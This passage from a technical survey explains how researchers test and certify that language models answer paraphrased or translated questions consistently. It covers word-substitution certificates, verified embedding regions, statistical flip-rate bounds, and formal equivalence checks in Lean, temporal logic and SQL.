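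Noam Chomsky replied that evidence leaves every scientific theory open in this way, and that nobody concludes from this that physics has no facts. Gareth Evans argued that the ways speakers combine words narrow the choice of translations. If speakers refuse to say "white gavagai" of a brown rabbit with a white foot, "gavagai" probably doesn't mean a part of a rabbit.

A tester can leave this dispute open. Both of Quine's manuals fit what speakers say, so choosing between them wouldn't help catch the missing "not" in the German mathematics problem. To catch it, the tester needs people who read both languages and agree on ordinary cases.

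### Answers that should depend on the language

Even a perfectly translated question may need a different answer, because the language of a question is evidence about where the user lives. Qi, Wang and colleagues give the example of whether to leave a tip in a restaurant. The right answer is usually yes for someone who asks in English and no for someone who asks in Japanese.

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, built a test from 44 questions of this kind, which ask for facts such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age without naming a country. Translators put the questions into 12 languages and supplied the answers for 49 places. When 32 models answered in languages other than English, 50% of their replies included the American answer, although coincidence would account for only 26%. On average, 6.5% of replies gave the American answer instead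 of the local one, and another 17.5% gave both.

A model that gave the American answer in every language would be perfectly consistent across languages but wrong for most users. A test that uses translation as R would reward this over-invariance. Giving different answers in different languages isn't always enough, because a language rarely identifies one country. In the test, which covers 20 places where people speak Spanish, models favoured the more populous ones.

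Training a model to be consistent across languages could make it less accurate on culture-dependent questions. Qi, Wang and colleagues compared several training methods, including one from Liu and colleagues. Training with that method on all the languages together raised RankC by 13 to 20 points on factual questions. Qi, Wang and colleagues found no general loss of accuracy on culture-dependent questions when the model chose from a list. When it wrote its own answers, accuracy sometimes fell slightly, mainly in languages other than English.

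As with the two questions about a fire, a tester can avoid penalising local answers by naming the country in every version. If the versions don't name a country, the tester shouldn't require the answers to match, and a careful model would include the assumed country in its answer.

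## What can be proved about a model's answers to paraphrases?

A proof can show that a model's answer stays the same for every text in a set, including texts nobody has written yet. Passing any number of tests cannot establish such exact invariance. The proof needs a precise definition of the set, which "all paraphrases of this question" lacks. Researchers have instead proved results about every text that a list of word substitutes can produce, every point in a region of embedding space, and a model's average behaviour on prompts from a given generator.

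### Every combination of substitute words

Suppose a film review has ten words and each word has five acceptable substitutes. Counting the original word, each position has six options, so the review has 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, versions. Longer texts have far too many versions to try. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) counted a median of 10³¹ versions for IMDB reviews. They trained the first models that came with a proof that no combination of these substitutes would produce a wrong label.

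Their method, interval bound propagation, works like this:

1. Look up the vectors for each word in the text and for its substitutes.
2. At each position, record the lowest and highest value in every coordinate. This gives the smallest box that contains all the vectors for that position.
3. Work through the network layer by layer, calculating the lowest and highest value that each intermediate number could take.
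4. Look at the range of the final score. If the whole range falls on the positive side, no combination of substitutes can make the model label the review negative.

For the ten-word review, the calculation starts from 60 word vectors instead of 60 million texts.

A box also contains points that aren't words. Suppose the vector for "good" is (3, 1), the vector for "fine" is (1, 2), and a toy model adds the two numbers and calls a one-word review positive if the total exceeds 2.5. The words score 4 and 3, so both get the right label. But the box runs from 1 to 3 in the first coordinate and from 1 to 2 in the second, so the calculated range is 2 to 5, which extends below 2.5, and the method can't certify the review. The method never certifies a review whose label some substitution would change, but it can fail to certify a safe one, and the calculated range tends to overshoot the true range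 by more with every layer.

Jia and colleagues reduced the excess by training the model to keep its calculated worst case small. Their best model was provably correct on every version for 74.2% of 1,000 IMDB reviews. It stayed correct on 75.0% under a search for damaging substitutions, so the proof missed very few reviews where the model was correct on every version. With ordinary training, the same kind of network was provably correct for only 0.1% of reviews and stayed correct on 7.9% under the search. Robust training also lowered accuracy on the original reviews from 89% to 81%.

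These certificates depend on which substitutes the researchers allowed. For each word, they took up to eight nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors designed to keep antonyms apart, then dropped those that made the text much less probable under a language model. One of their examples replaces "best" with "better". This change probably doesn't affect whether a review is favourable, but it could matter a lot for a question about which film the reviewer ranked first.

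The researchers also considered giving all neighbouring words the same vector, which would have guaranteed invariance without further proof. This was useless because chains of neighbours put 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words into a single class that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They therefore allowed each word in the original text to be substituted only once, which is a form of the limit on rewording steps described earlier.

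### How much of language this covers

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) argue in *The King is Naked* that robustness to word substitution captures only a narrow part of language. In their example, a certificate for "the movie was good" can cover "the film was nice" but not "an enjoyable thriller", which no word-for-word substitution produces. They add that the substitutes may not suit the task, since many embeddings place "good" close to "bad".

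In the same study, training with interval bounds mostly didn't help small sentiment classifiers with negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm. On mixed-sentiment sentences built from templates, one type of network fell from 47% accuracy to 28–29%. Another type improved on negation from 38% to 47–50%, which is still no better than guessing between two labels. BERT, a much larger model with no robust training, scored 79% on negation and 70% on mixed sentiment.

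The experiment doesn't show that any certificate was false, because the certificates never covered negation, which should change a sentence's label. These networks were also trained on small regions around word vectors rather than on lists of substitutes. Jia and colleagues call their kind of robustness "necessary (but not sufficient)" for understanding language. The results are still evidence against the hope that a model trained to ignore substitutions will also handle harder changes of wording.

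La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose testing "semantic robustness" instead. A tester picks a linguistic rule, such as negation, generates texts that follow it, and requires the model's average accuracy on them to fall no more than a small amount τ below its usual accuracy. This test covers much more varied wording, but its result is a measured average rather than a proof, and the tester needs the right label for every generated text.

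### A region around a sentence

To cover rewordings that change a sentence's structure, a verifier can work with embeddings of whole sentences. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, apply this to laws that require a chatbot to admit that it isn't human. Users can ask about this in countless ways, including "Are you a Robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?", and a classifier has to recognise them all. The researchers built one classifier for such questions and another for medical queries. Their procedure has five steps:

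1. Take a known question and generate variants of it by adding typing errors, changing or reordering words, and asking a language model for rephrasings.
2. Use a sentence encoder to turn the question and its variants into vectors.
3. Enclose the vectors in a box, after rotating the axes so that the box fits tightly.
4. Train the classifier on the points in the box that it finds hardest.
5. Use a verification program to check whether the classifier gives every point in the box the same label.

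If the check succeeds, it proves that the classifier gives the same label to all sentences whose embeddings lie in the box. The check also requires that label to be the intended one, so a classifier that is consistently wrong in the box fails.

It is hard to know which sentences have embeddings inside the box. Most points near a sentence's embedding correspond to no sentence, whereas every point near a photograph is also an image. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) notes that a ball around one sentence embedding may contain no other valid sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap. They also use the term when an encoder puts sentences with different meanings close together.

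They compared several kinds of region by the share of regions that a verifier could prove and the share of newly generated variants that fell inside them. The table gives their results for a classifier without robust training.

| Region | Robot questions: verified | Robot questions: variants inside | Medical queries: verified | Medical queries: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny cube around each sentence | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
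| Cube ten times as wide | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Box around each sentence's variants | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |
| One box for the whole class | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |

The tiny cubes are easy to verify because they contain almost nothing. For medical queries, they held 10 of 11,209 variants, so reporting only the first figure, 97.9%, would be very misleading. Boxes fitted to a sentence's variants do better than cubes of similar volume. Robust training with a more precise verifier raised the share of these boxes that could be verified to 45% for robot questions and 82% for medical queries.

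The coverage figures in the table include regions that failed verification, so they don't show how many variants have a guarantee. In a later experiment that used variants from a stronger paraphraser and counted only verified boxes, the best classifiers had guarantees for 70.6% of variants of medical queries and 21.7% of variants of robot questions. The researchers drew the boxes using the same kinds of program that generated these variants, so coverage of real users' wording could well be lower.

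### Wrong sentences in a verified region

A box can also contain sentences that differ in meaning from the original. When Casadio and colleagues used the language model Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" This leaves out the question of whether the chatbot is human, but a box drawn around Vicuna's rephrasings still contains it. If the verifier succeeds on that box, it proves that the classifier will treat the new sentence as asking whether the chatbot is human, so the proof guarantees over-invariance.

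The researchers measure this problem by embedding error, the percentage of regions that contain at least one sentence from the wrong class. It was highest for robot questions, at 0.09% (3 of 3,400 regions), and zero for medical queries. One region for questions about being a robot contained "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?". The researchers conclude that the problem is real but not severe.

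That conclusion seems too optimistic. The number of errors varies with the classifier even when the boxes stay the same, so the count apparently includes only verified boxes. About 744 boxes were verified in the worst case, and 3 of those is 0.4%. More importantly, the measure counts only sentences that started in the wrong class, along with their variants. It omits rephrasings of sentences from the right class that lost the original meaning, as some of Vicuna's did. When two annotators checked 50 of Vicuna's rephrasings of robot questions, one judged that 20% no longer had the right label and the other said 24%. They often disagreed about which ones, and a similarity filter would have removed some, but any that remained were inside the boxes by construction.

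How much this matters depends on how the classifier is used. Casadio and colleagues propose putting a small verified classifier in front of a language model to send sensitive questions to a fixed set of replies. If it mistakes "You a chump" for a question about robots, the user is told unnecessarily that the chatbot is a machine, which is a minor nuisance compared with missing a real question. The same mistake could be dangerous in a classifier that certifies requests as safe to answer.

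### How large a model the proofs can handle

The verified classifiers had only about 4,200 parameters each, with 30 numbers as input and layers of 128 and 2 units. The proof did not cover the sentence encoder, which had at least 22 million parameters. Casadio and colleagues put the limit for the best verifier at tens of millions of parameters, while even BERT has about 110 million.

Depth is as much of an obstacle as size. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) got no usable result from applying interval bounds to BERT, because the calculated ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers. In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) replaced intervals with zonotopes, shapes that give tighter bounds because they track how numbers vary together. They verified whole transformers, the type of network behind current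 language models, but only small ones. The task was to predict from a description of a person whether their income exceeded $50,000, and the prediction had to stay the same when gender-related words changed.

The researchers certified 90% of 50 sentences for a model with 8 transformer blocks but only 12% for one with 10 blocks, although both models were 88% accurate. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the larger model was less fair or just harder to verify. They had also trained the word embeddings beforehand to give pairs such as "man" and "woman" nearly identical vectors, and then used those embeddings to choose which words to treat as equivalent. The certificates are valid, but part of the invariance they prove comes from that earlier training.

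Randomised smoothing works with larger models. It runs a classifier on many randomly altered copies of a text and takes the most common answer. Casadio and colleagues list work that applied it to models with around a billion parameters. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and it covers the most common answer, not the model's answer to a single query.

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied region proofs to classifiers that detect toxic text, including one built on Llama 3.1 8B, but verified only the last step, a weighted sum followed by a function that turns it into a probability. They drew boxes around the internal states that toxic examples produce just before this step. The lowest possible score in a box comes from taking whichever end of each coordinate's range lowers the score, so a single calculation finds it exactly. The proof does not cover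 how the model turns a text into that internal state.

Every kind of box that Kezins and colleagues tried contained points that the classifier would label harmless. They call these points safety holes, but they can't turn them back into text, so the points alone don't show that any toxic message would get through. For Llama, the single box also contained only 23% of held-out toxic examples. A new text falls outside the box if it is out of range in just one of thousands of coordinates. The model is about two million times larger than the earlier classifiers, but the proof still covers only a very small part of it. The researchers say that defining a meaningful neighbourhood of texts remains an open problem.

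### Statistical certificates

A statistical certificate treats the model as a black box, so the model's size doesn't matter. The tester draws random pairs from a generator, counts the flips, and calculates an upper limit on the flip rate for all the pairs the generator could produce.

Suppose 300 independent pairs produce no flips. If the true flip rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives:

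p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If the true flip rate were above 0.99%, a run of 300 pairs without a flip would happen less than 5% of the time, so the tester can report with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. One flip would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and three flips to about 2.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs without a flip.

The pairs have to be independent. Ten rewordings of each of 30 questions also make 300 pairs, but a model's stability on those 30 questions is much weaker evidence about other questions. The tester also can't keep repeating the test until a model passes. Among 20 models that each flip on 1% of pairs, we would expect one to pass by luck.

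The certificate is also weaker than exact invariance, since a flip rate just under 1% still allows nearly 10,000 flips in a million pairs. The limit applies only to this paraphrase generator and prompt, so changing either requires a new certificate.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a programming language for writing such certificates. The programmer describes a set of scenarios as a graph, and the program picks random parts of the graph, turns them into prompts and checks the responses. It then calculates limits with the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives the same kind of bound as the example above. Lumos can also compare responses to pairs of prompts, as in tests of counterfactual fairness, where the prompts differ in, say, a person's gender. A test of paraphrases has the same form, with each pair counted as one observation.

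Some of the clearest results from Chaudhary and colleagues are certificates that a model fails. One shows, with 95% confidence, that the small model Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information on a distribution of adversarial prompts. They argue that statistical certificates are the strongest guarantees available for deployed systems, because proofs about a model's internals don't scale and companies don't release the parameters of their best models. They seem right about large models today, but the programmer still has to decide which prompts belong in the graph. In one of their examples, an edge joins two questions if an embedding-based measure of text similarity rates them as closely related.

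Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, study a single fixed prompt, so their method doesn't handle pairs. They want to know how likely a model is to give a harmful response when it samples its words. If harm is rare, ordinary sampling may never produce an example, and the lower limit stays at zero. (They use the two-sided version of the Clopper–Pearson formula, which would give 1.2% instead of 1% for 300 pairs without a flip.)

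One way to put a lower limit on the probability of a harmful response is to search the tree of possible responses, in which each branch is a next token with a known probability. Researchers steer the search towards harmful responses and add up the probabilities of those they find. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, however poor the search, so this lower limit needs no confidence level. It does depend on the classifier or person who decides what counts as harmful.

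The same idea could extend to pairs of wordings. Suppose a search finds that one wording of the Homeland question yields Showtime with probability at least 0.8, and another yields HBO with probability at least 0.7. Showtime then has probability at most 0.3 under the second wording, so the two distributions differ by at least 0.5. That would prove a violation even for a model that samples its answers. If Showtime instead had probability at least 0.95 under both wordings, the distributions could differ by at most 0.05, which would prove approximate invariance for that pair. The tester would need access to the model's token probabilities.

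### From the proved set to paraphrases

Each of these guarantees is sound for the proxy relation it uses. Extending one to paraphrases requires showing that the proxy includes the paraphrases that matter and excludes pairs that need different answers. Word substitution misses the paraphrase "An enjoyable thriller", and a box includes Vicuna's question about enjoying conversation, which is not a paraphrase. Enlarging the region or the list of substitutes usually reduces the first kind of error and increases the second. No verifier can check for either kind of error, because its input is the proxy, not the meaning of the texts.

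People can check the second kind by reading samples. In the example with 300 pairs, suppose readers find that 90% of the generator's pairs are valid paraphrases. Even if every flip within the certified limit fell on a valid pair, the flip rate among valid pairs would be at most 0.99%/0.9, or 1.1%, so the invalid pairs barely weaken the limit. But they make a perfect score suspicious, because if even 2.4% of the pairs need different answers, as in the earlier example of a faulty paraphraser, a model that always answers correctly has less than one chance in a thousand of producing no flips in 300 pairs.

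The first kind of error is harder to find because the missing paraphrases don't appear in the generator's output. A tester can collect rewordings from real users and count how many fall inside the proved set, but this again only estimates coverage for that group of users.

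## Where do rewordings have a checkable meaning?

Some texts can be translated into a formal language. A sentence from a mathematics textbook can become a theorem statement, a question about sales a database query, and a safety requirement a logical formula. In these areas, a tester can define the input relation R by comparing the formal versions instead of the texts.

Let g(x) be the formal object that text x expresses, and write ≡ for equivalence between formal objects. Then define:

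R(x, x′) holds if g(x) ≡ g(x′).

If ≡ is an equivalence relation, so is R:

1. Since g(x) ≡ g(x), R is reflexive, and since g(x) ≡ g(x′) implies g(x′) ≡ g(x), R is symmetric.
2. If g(x) ≡ g(x′) and g(x′) ≡ g(x″), then g(x) ≡ g(x″), so R is transitive.

The texts therefore sort into classes, and no chain of rewordings leads out of a class.

The proof assumes that g gives each text one formal object. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) notes that one sentence may have several formal versions that differ in names or structure. This is harmless if the versions are equivalent, but an ambiguous sentence has versions that aren't. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "every request is followed by a grant", where the grant could come in the same step, in the next step or at any later time. If sharing one reading were enough for R, this sentence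 would be related to both "every request is granted at once" and "every request is granted in the next step", which aren't equivalent. R would then be a tolerance relation again. Someone has to choose a reading for each ambiguous text or leave the text out.

### Two requirements with one formula

Linear temporal logic describes how a system behaves over time. In this logic, G means "at every moment from now on" and F means "now or at some later moment". Andresel and colleagues give "Every message is eventually delivered" and "No message is left undelivered" the same formula:

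G(message → F delivered)

A more literal translation of the second sentence would be G ¬(message ∧ G ¬delivered), meaning that a message never appears without a delivery at some point. The two formulas are equivalent, because the part after the first G can be rewritten step by step:

¬(message ∧ G ¬delivered)
= message → ¬G ¬delivered
= message → F delivered

The last step holds because "not undelivered for ever" means "delivered at some point".

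A program can check whether two formulas are equivalent by searching for a possible history of the system that satisfies one and violates the other. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent. "Every message is delivered immediately" becomes G(message → delivered). A history in which a message waits one step for delivery violates this formula but satisfies the other two, so it is not equivalent to either of them.

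### Which formal objects count as equivalent

Logical equivalence is too loose a test of whether two theorems have the same meaning. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, point out that 1 + 1 = 2 is provably equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. Both now have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, so each implies the other. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, add that stronger provers make this worse, because they can prove more unrelated pairs equivalent. Lean's own strict notion of equality can reject statements that do have the same meaning. It treats 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 = 2 as the same statement, but x + y = z and y + x = z as different statements.

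Both papers define a relation in between. Yu and colleagues compare assumptions and conclusions separately, so "if P then Q" and its contrapositive, "if not Q then not P", count as different. Li and colleagues require a chain of permitted steps in each direction, such as rearranging the logic or applying an equation from Lean's library. Every step is a valid implication, so the two statements are logically equivalent however long the chains are, which chains of rough paraphrases don't guarantee.

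All these relations are equivalence relations, so a tester can choose the one that suits the task. A theorem and its contrapositive must get the same answer if the model is judging whether a statement is true, but they may need different translations if it is translating a textbook faithfully.

A program can always decide whether two formulas of linear temporal logic are equivalent, but no program can do this for every pair of theorem statements or database queries. On 1,303 pairs of theorem statements, Li and colleagues' search accepted no non-equivalent pairs but found only 65.6% of the equivalent ones.

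### Rewording theorems that Lean has checked

*FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses formal mathematics to test models on ordinary English. GPT-4o reworded 103 Lean-verified theorems in up to eight ways each, such as by reversing a comparison or replacing "prime" with its definition. Nine models then judged each wording TRUE or FALSE. The main results cover 50 of the theorems, with about six rewordings each.

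Lean checked the original theorems but not the rewordings. The researchers checked the rewordings with a computer algebra program where they could, relied on templates for some kinds, and had an expert read every one that unpacked a definition or changed the terminology.

These checks missed many errors in one family, which changes connectives such as "if". Two annotators examined 15 of its rewordings, and 7 (47%) were wrong. For example, one original theorem was that if a number divides two others, it divides their sum. GPT-4o reworded this as "a number divides the sum of two numbers exactly when it divides each", which is false, since 2 divides 1 + 1 but not 1. Models that answered FALSE were right but were scored as wrong. Removing the seven rewordings cut this family's failure rate from 22% to about 11%. With only 15 examples, the true share of bad rewordings could be from about 21% to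 73%, and the annotators agreed only moderately (kappa 0.47).

### The audit of MathCheck

Thomas and Thomas also propose a way to find bad rewordings automatically, by flagging those where most models answer the original correctly but fail on the new version. They applied it to MathCheck, a benchmark of mathematics problems, using four models. It flagged 4 of 129 groups (3.1%), and removing these moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

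Before the audit, each of the four models was only one group away from the next. The percentages in the paper correspond to 123, 122, 121 and 120 groups right out of 129. GPT-4o had matched the answer key on three of the flagged groups, which the other models failed, so it fell to 119 while the others kept their totals. The method makes such a drop likely because it removes items that most models fail, so only a model that disagrees with the majority can lose marks. The audit shows that a few doubtful items can decide a close ranking, but this ranking was barely established because it rested on gaps of one group.

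One of the flagged rewordings may also preserve the meaning. It changed "0.5 hours" a day to "30 minutes" a day, and all four models then calculated 2,100 instead of 35. The two amounts are equal, so the models made the mistake unless the rewording also dropped a unit elsewhere, as the paper's label "unit-stripping" may imply. This kind of filter can't distinguish a bad rewording from a good one that most models get wrong, which is what an invariance test is meant to find.

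The filter also misses errors. The researchers found four other faulty rewordings by reading some groups themselves. In the original version of one problem, Alex weighs 2 less than four times Grace's weight of 125, or 498, but the most natural reading of the garbled rewording gives 998. The filter did not flag this rewording because the models still gave the original answer.

### Flips on theorems a model gets right

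To separate instability from ignorance, Thomas and Thomas counted only theorems that a model answered correctly in the original wording. They measured how often at least one rewording that had passed the audit changed the answer. All the models got 43 of the 50 originals right. Of these 43, DeepSeek V3 changed its answer on 2 (4.7%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 18 (41.9%).

The gap between Haiku and DeepSeek is too large to be chance, but its size is uncertain. The paper reports that Haiku flipped about nine times as often. With one more flip by DeepSeek, the ratio would have been six. On the 84 theorems that every model got right in the full set of 103, DeepSeek's flip rate was 9.5% and Haiku's was 41.7%, a ratio of just over four. The full set includes the original 50 theorems, although the paper calls it independent. The models in between were too close to rank.

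The rate also depends on the number of rewordings, since each one adds a chance to fail. If each of six rewordings had the same independent chance of failing, Haiku's rate of 41.9% would correspond to about 9% per rewording, and DeepSeek's rate to about 1%.

Chance variation explains few of the flips. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each item, Haiku reliably failed on at least one rewording of 35.4% of the theorems it knew, or 37.5% counting borderline cases. Haiku also wasn't answering TRUE to everything. The researchers made a false version of each theorem with one subtle change, such as dropping an assumption, and Haiku averaged 89.3% accuracy across the true and false statements. It was steadier on the false ones, wrongly accepting at least one rewording of 14.6% of those it had first rejected.

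More accurate models tended to flip less, with a rank correlation of −0.57 between accuracy on the original wordings and the flip rate. The abstract of *FormInv* in the conference programme calls the flip rate "largely orthogonal to accuracy", which doesn't fit a correlation of that size. The full paper drops the phrase and says the rate still tracks capability. With only nine models, even −0.57 could be chance, so the data don't settle how closely accuracy and flip rate are related.

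### When a model writes the formal version

A system can guarantee invariance by translating a text into a formal object and then working only from that object. If g translates the text and h computes the answer from the translation, the system's answer is f(x) = h(g(x)), so two texts with the same g(x) must get the same answer. *QO-Bench* (2026) describes one of its systems as "invariant by design" because it builds database queries from a structured specification and never uses the question's wording. But users write in English, and if a language model translates their questions into specifications, rewording can change the translation.

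Moore and Shah (2025), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, tested how rewording affects autoformalisation, the translation of mathematics into a formal language. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned formal statements into English, which gave new wordings of existing problems, and then translated the English back. Rewording often helped. Claude's first attempt at a Lean statement compiled 37.5% of the time with the original English and 47.2% with its own rewording, but GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 9.7% to 7.0%. Moore and Shah checked the rewordings only by embedding similarity. They scored the output by whether it compiled and how many words it shared with a reference, and neither measure shows whether two formal statements mean the same thing.

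In *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026) reworded theorems using fixed rules, such as replacing "if … then" with "whenever", then used a program to try to prove that the Lean outputs for the two wordings were equivalent. Depending on the model, between 19% and 56% of pairs passed. In most failures, at least one output didn't compile, often because the model had invented a name that isn't in Lean's library. When both compiled, they were usually equivalent. The exact shares are unreliable, because a pair could pass only if both outputs compiled, yet the paper reports that this happened in just 7% to 21% of pairs for the four OpenAI models. Still, the main problem seems to be writing valid Lean rather than misunderstanding the reworded theorem.

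Andresel and colleagues tested translation into temporal logic on two groups of three equivalent sentences, which is enough to illustrate failures but not to estimate how often they occur. Without their additional tools, a 14-billion-parameter model translated "Every message is eventually delivered" and "Every message will sooner or later be delivered" into the same wrong formula, which requires deliveries to continue forever even if nobody sends a message. With some of the tools, it got both sentences right but mistranslated "No message is left undelivered" as a requirement that delivery happen at every moment.

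### Database questions

SQL is a formal language for querying databases. Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, had models write ten English questions for each of 1,000 SQL queries and then translate the questions back into SQL. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 77.4% on the benchmark's original questions to 65.2% on the new ones, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 62.9% to 42.5%. On a second benchmark, a larger Llama model's accuracy changed less, falling by up to about 7 points on some groups of queries and rising slightly on others.

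Some of the larger drops may come from bad rewordings. Each model answered questions it had reworded itself, so a weak model faced its own paraphrasing mistakes. One original question asks for each continent's id, name and number of countries. The paper presents "What is the distribution of countries across different continents?" as equivalent, but this doesn't say which columns to return. Safarzadeh and colleagues estimate from a similarity cutoff that over 98% of their rewordings are reliable. In *SPENCE* (2026), people who read 300 rewordings of database questions judged just over 85% equivalent.

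These studies usually check a query by running it and comparing its result with a reference query's. Two queries can match on one database and differ on another. *SQLStructEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding a minimum. One query returns every row tied for the lowest value and another returns just one row, so their results match only when there is no tie.

Comparing the structure of queries is too strict a test of whether they mean the same thing. Zhou and colleagues tested models on 200 questions with rewordings that people had checked. The share of questions for which at least one rewording changed a model's most common query structure ranged from 19.5% for Gemini 3 Pro to 90% for GPT-5-mini. Many of these changes could be harmless. For example, counting singers and counting singers' IDs give the same total if every singer has an ID.

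### Matching the English to the formal object

Everything so far assumes that g is right. A proof checker such as Lean can verify a proof of a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the English. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) calls manual evaluation by people who know the formal language the most reliable check available. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) uses a language-model judge instead, which brings back the problems of such judges.

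Even standard translations can be inexact. The formula G(message → F delivered) doesn't record which message each delivery belongs to. If two messages arrive and the system delivers only one afterwards, the formula is still true even though the other is lost. In *FormInv*, one theorem states that the square root of every real number is at least zero. Lean accepts this because its library defines the square root of a negative number as zero, but a reader who doesn't use that convention could reasonably object. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted one wording of this theorem and rejected another that put the zero first. Those answers conflict under either convention, so the test found a real inconsistency even though the correct answer is debatable.

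Formal objects reduce both the number of human judgements needed and the damage from mistakes. Comparing ten wordings with each other takes 45 judgements, while matching each to a formal object takes ten. Wrongly linking two wordings merges their whole classes, but matching a wording to the wrong formal object misplaces only that wording.

### A list of wordings that people approve

Where no formal language fits, people can list the wordings that count as equivalent. Suppose a bank wants its assistant to treat all requests for an account balance the same way. Staff collect 40 ways of asking, and reviewers remove any that could mean something else, such as "What do I owe?" The approved list is one equivalence class, and each other kind of request gets its own list. If no wording appears on two lists, "is on the same list as" is an equivalence relation on the listed wordings.

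A tester can run all 40 wordings on the list. If a deterministic model gives the same answer to each, it is exactly invariant over that list. This result has no sampling error and doesn't rely on a paraphraser or judge to choose the inputs. Anyone who doubts it can read the list and dispute an entry. Reviewers can leave out any wording they disagree about, so they don't have to settle every borderline case.

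Crowd workers can write the rewordings. For *Dr.Spider* (2023), a benchmark of database questions, each worker saw a short description of the database and reworded questions, assuming the answer would stay the same. One approved example changes "What is the code of airport that has the highest number of flights?" to "Which airport has the most flights? List its code."

Placeholders let a short list of phrasings cover more questions. With 20 approved phrasings of "Which network did [programme] premiere on?", a tester can fill in 500 programme titles and get 10,000 questions without reviewing each one, as long as no title changes how a phrasing reads. ParaRel's hand-written phrasings use placeholders this way.

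An approved list can also settle an ambiguity. "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" could apply only when both a and b are false, or whenever at least one of them is. Andresel and colleagues store English sentences paired with formulas and show the model the examples closest to the sentence being translated. When they changed the formula stored with this sentence, the model's translation changed to match. An organisation can therefore record which reading it intends, although the model may still not follow the example.

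The guarantee covers only the wordings on the list. A customer who types "how much have I got left" gets no guarantee if that wording is missing, however obvious its meaning. The bank can count how many real requests match an entry and add common wordings that are missing, but people will keep finding new ways to ask. Software could match an unlisted request to the nearest entry, but that match would depend on an embedding or a language model, so the guarantee wouldn't extend to it.
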